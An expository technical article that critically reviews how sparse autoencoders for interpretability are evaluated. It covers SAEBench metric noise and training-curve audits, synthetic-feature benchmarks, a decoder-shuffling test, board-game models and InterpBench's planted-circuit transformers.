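In May 2026 Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, published an audit of six of its metrics. He ran each metric five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents and changed only the random seed, which determines choices such as which latents to sample. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise. The table shows some of the results. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

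| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average of Cause and Isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause alone | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
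| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish. Both scores contain noise, so if s is the standard deviation of one run, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 · s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, and the t-distribution allows for this with a multiplier of 2.78 at the usual 95% level:

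minimum reliable difference = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 · s

For SCR with 500 ablated latents, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 · 0.022 = 0.086, so if one SAE scores 0.35 and another 0.42, the gap of 0.07 could easily be noise. For TPP with 50 ablated latents, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the average score.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With S runs of each SAE, the formula becomes t · s · √(2/S), which gives about 2.27 · s for three runs and 1.46 · s for five. Chanin prints 1.6 and 1.0, but these are too low for his formula. Five runs of each SAE would lower the threshold for SCR with 500 latents to 0.032.

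Running a test more times does not remove every chance effect from its results. On sparse probing with one latent, the narrower Gemma Scope SAE led by 0.034, which is large enough to establish with averages of five runs but not with single runs. However, the lead vanished on sae-probes, so it apparently depended on which datasets the designers had picked.

RAVEL's average of its Cause and Isolation scores varies much less between runs than either score does. The standard deviation is 0.019 for Cause and 0.018 for Isolation, but only 0.001 for their average, so when Cause rises, Isolation must fall by almost the same amount. Chanin recommends reporting the average and avoiding the separate scores, but only the separate scores can reveal an intervention that changes nothing. It is better to report all three and average each separate score over several runs.

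The thresholds also do not transfer well between SAEs. Chanin says noise differs between SAEs by up to about twofold, but his tables contain larger differences. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. The minimum reliable difference for the GPT-2 small SAE is 0.236, which is larger than its average score of 0.222.

### Following a score through training

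An SAE should generally get better as it trains, so its score on a good metric should rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Each was trained for 1.5 billion tokens and scored at 28 checkpoints.

Reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's average all improved during training, but SCR and TPP got worse with 500 ablated latents. With 10 ablated latents, TPP rose slightly for all four SAEs, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

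Chanin says the decline implies the absurd conclusion that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but he measured these slopes only after the first 100 million tokens, so they don't support that inference. The decline could also be real, since the pressure for sparsity encourages absorption, and an SAE might separate concepts less cleanly as it learns to use fewer latents.

The number of ablated latents may also be wrong. Suppose that early in training 300 latents carry some information about gender, and later five latents carry all of it. At that later stage, ablating 500 latents would remove 495 that are unrelated to gender, including some that the classifier needs to recognise professions. SCR would then fall because the SAE had improved. The training curves don't show which explanation is correct.

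Designers usually need metrics that can distinguish SAEs that are nearly alike, which is a harder test. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups drawn at each training step. He trained each version three times, then divided the variance of every score into variance between versions, between training runs of the same version, and between checkpoints within a run.

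In simulations with pure noise, the first part exceeded 20% of the total less than once in 1,000 trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 20% for only 7 of the 34 scores. Three of the seven measure reconstruction error in closely related ways, a fourth is the share of latents that ever activate, and the other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's average.

The exact count depends on the statistical test. The simulated noise was independent at every checkpoint, but real checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. A standard analysis of variance can account for this by treating each run as one observation. It multiplies the first part by three, the number of runs, and divides by the second part. To pass, a score needs a result above about 4.1. RAVEL's average gets 3 · 0.25/0.26 ≈ 2.9 and fails. The KL divergence from splicing, which is not among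 the seven, gets 3 · 0.12/0.04 = 9 and passes. About ten of the 34 scores pass this test, which still supports the broader conclusion that most SAEBench scores cannot reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

The metrics also gave inconsistent rankings of the four similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.08 for these SAEs, compared with 0.44 for the four very different ones.

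### Activations built from known features

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check validity, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could compute, and nobody has a list of the true features in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around this by generating artificial activations from features they chose themselves:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, and adjust them to reduce their overlap.
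2. For each sample, decide at random which features are active. The most common have a probability of about 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, and some features tend to occur together.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and only one child of a parent can be active at a time.
4. Give each active feature a random strength, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results plus a constant vector.

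About 34 features are active in an average sample. An SAE trains on the resulting vectors without seeing the directions. Two scores then compare it with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages how well their directions agree:

MCC = average over pairs of |cosine similarity of latent and feature|

For example, if the features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the latents along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), MCC is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The other score, F1, tests whether a latent is active at the right times. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches:

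F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a latent is active on 100 samples, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature appears in 120 samples altogether, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.

The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate some of it.

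Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the problem to how SAEs are designed and trained, because every feature here is a direction, as SAEs assume. But their SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and an SAE with so few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent. They argue that the mismatch is realistic, since SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. Even so, part of the gap comes from training a small SAE to reconstruct all the features.

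The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the training experiments, but on this benchmark it ranks a design with poor feature recovery first.

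### Which scores follow the truth

Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, with tasks such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active. He could not do this for RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need a real language model or real text. He then scored 35 SAEs, five designs at seven L0 levels each. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. "Covered" features are the 4,096 most common features, which we could expect an SAE of this width to learn.

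| Score | 1 latent (probing) or 10 (TPP, SCR) | 4 or 100 latents | 16 or 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single covered features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of covered features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, covered features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare to be covered | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, covered features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

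Sparse probing correlates fairly well with MCC but less well with F1, because a probe can learn to ignore a latent's weak, mistaken activations. For single features with 16 latents, the correlation with F1 is −0.22. Chanin accepts a metric if it tracks either MCC or F1. The single-feature test with 16 latents also barely distinguishes between SAEs, since almost all of them got over 99% right, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

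TPP is unrelated to MCC when 10 latents are ablated. When more are ablated, TPP correlates with MCC more strongly for features the SAE has no room to represent than for features it should represent. This suggests that TPP measures how features mix rather than how well the SAE separates them.

SCR scores depend on how many latents the evaluator ablates. With 500, better SAEs get lower scores. With 10, scores correlate with SAE quality at 0.65. But when Chanin built a perfect SAE, whose latents had exactly the right directions and values for the covered features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it. A likely reason, also suggested for the training curves, is that if a perfect SAE represents the unwanted signal with one or two latents, the evaluator removes eight or nine others that the classifier may need.

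The evidence against SCR with 10 latents is weaker than the evidence against TPP. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the artificial data and found correlations for SCR between −0.10 and 0.90. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items varies widely by chance. Sparse probing had a correlation of zero on one of the same variants, which he attributes to the shape of the MCC curve rather than a fault in the metric, and SCR's low correlations could have the same explanation.

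These correlations apply to real models only if the artificial features resemble real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in language models may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features a model has or how strongly they are correlated. Their benchmark could also lack some property of real activations that nobody has thought of.

Artificial data also can't test whether an SAE explains how a model uses the features, because there are no later layers and no output. Suppose an activation contains two features, and only the first affects the rest of the model. An SAE that recovers both gets an MCC of 1, while one that recovers only the first, and whose other latent fits noise, might get 0.5. Yet both SAEs recover the only feature that affects the output, so they are equally useful for explaining it. MCC measures whether an SAE describes the activation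 correctly, which is only one part of faithfulness.

### Shuffling the directions

Chanin's test on a real model does not require knowing the true features. He shuffled the decoder of the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but wrote another latent's direction. For comparison, he built an SAE with random weights and about the same L0. The scores come from three runs on a reduced set of tasks.

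| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not affect the top three scores because they use only the latents' values. A shuffled SAE would explain the model very badly, since its "France" latent might write the direction for commas. Yet sae-probes, the steadiest metric outside the reconstruction scores, cannot detect this. RAVEL fell well below 0.5, the score for an intervention that changes nothing, presumably because the scrambled reconstruction disrupted answers that should have stayed the same.

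SCR clearly detected the shuffling, although Chanin advises against using it. It can therefore detect a badly broken decoder even if it cannot rank good SAEs. TPP also fell, by 0.042, and Chanin counts this as a pass. But its scores varied so much that the minimum reliable difference for three runs is about 0.048, slightly more than the drop.

### Ten ablated latents or twenty

Chanin treats 10 ablated latents as the standard setting for SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues focused on 20 when they presented SAEBench, because a person could practically inspect that many, and reported similar trends from 5 to 50. The choice matters because SCR's correlation with MCC is still positive at 20 latents but falls to −0.31 by 50. At 20, SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens, and TPP had a variation of 36%.

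If one discards both metrics, the main SAEBench conclusions fare differently:

| Conclusion | What supports it without SCR and TPP |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best | Absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing |
| ReLU SAEs do worse than other designs | Loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL |
| Most designs separate concepts less well as they get wider | Absorption |
| Matryoshka SAEs get better at this as they get wider | Little, since their absorption worsens slightly |
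| Separation improves at an L0 above 400 | RAVEL |

The Matryoshka lead is the most reliable of these results, because the design also had the best MCC and F1 on artificial data. The claim that it improves with width is the most open to doubt. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, so the third row depends on a score that nobody has checked in the same way.

### Models that play board games

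Chess and Othello are a compromise between artificial data and language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models saw only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. Researchers therefore have a list of facts, such as "there is a knight on f3", that a good SAE should find. Chess has 8 · 8 · 12 = 768 such facts, one for each combination of square and type of piece.

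Two scores use this list. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single latent for each fact, averaged over all facts. Board reconstruction selects latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact, then uses them together to predict the position of every piece in new games.

The two can differ widely. Suppose ten latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different tenth of the positions that have one, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 for this fact is only 0.18. Together they detect every case, and board reconstruction is perfect.

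| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both scores clearly separate trained models from random ones, unlike automated interpretability on language models. SAEs with 8,192 latents also did better on both scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes were equal on L0 and loss recovered.

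People chose the list of facts, so an SAE gets no credit for finding a pattern that the model uses but nobody listed. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues added some strategic ideas, such as pinned pieces, but chose those by hand too. Both scores also measure the latents without changing them, so they cannot show whether a particular latent affects the model's choice of move.

### Transformers with planted circuits

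To test an account of a model's steps, researchers need a model whose steps they know. They can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, as in the earlier example that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". Such models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits. The circuits for 85 of them come from compiled programs, and the last model uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

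Their training procedure combines three goals:

1. Without any intervention, the model gives the correct output.
2. When an interchange intervention changes a part of the planted circuit, the output changes as it would in the original program.
3. When an interchange intervention changes any other part, the output stays the same.

The third goal, which they added to an earlier method, penalises hidden computation that the first two permit. For example, suppose the planted circuit computes 3x + 2 in part A, but the trained model also has parts B = x and C = −x and outputs A + B + C. The output is always right because B and C cancel. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping A changes the output from 5 to 14, as planned. But swapping only B changes it to 8, even though B is supposed to have no role.

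Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every such swap gave the right result on held-out inputs, then used them to test methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which tries removing connections and keeps those that matter to the output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison that relied on circuits people had found by hand was much less clear. Estimating effects with gradients averaged along a path came close to ACDC, while the simple gradient estimate did poorly. The path version did best on average in MIB.

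With a known circuit, researchers can check an explanation's steps without inferring them from the output. But the guarantee covers only interchange interventions on inputs the model was trained on. Gupta and colleagues point out that parts outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output. A search that uses zero ablation may therefore find a different circuit, as with the compiled program.

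The models are also much simpler than language models. Each performs a single task and has too few features to test how well SAEs handle overlapping directions. The second training goal discourages backups, since a backup would stop the output from changing when someone swaps a part of the circuit. A search method could therefore find every planted circuit and still miss the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.
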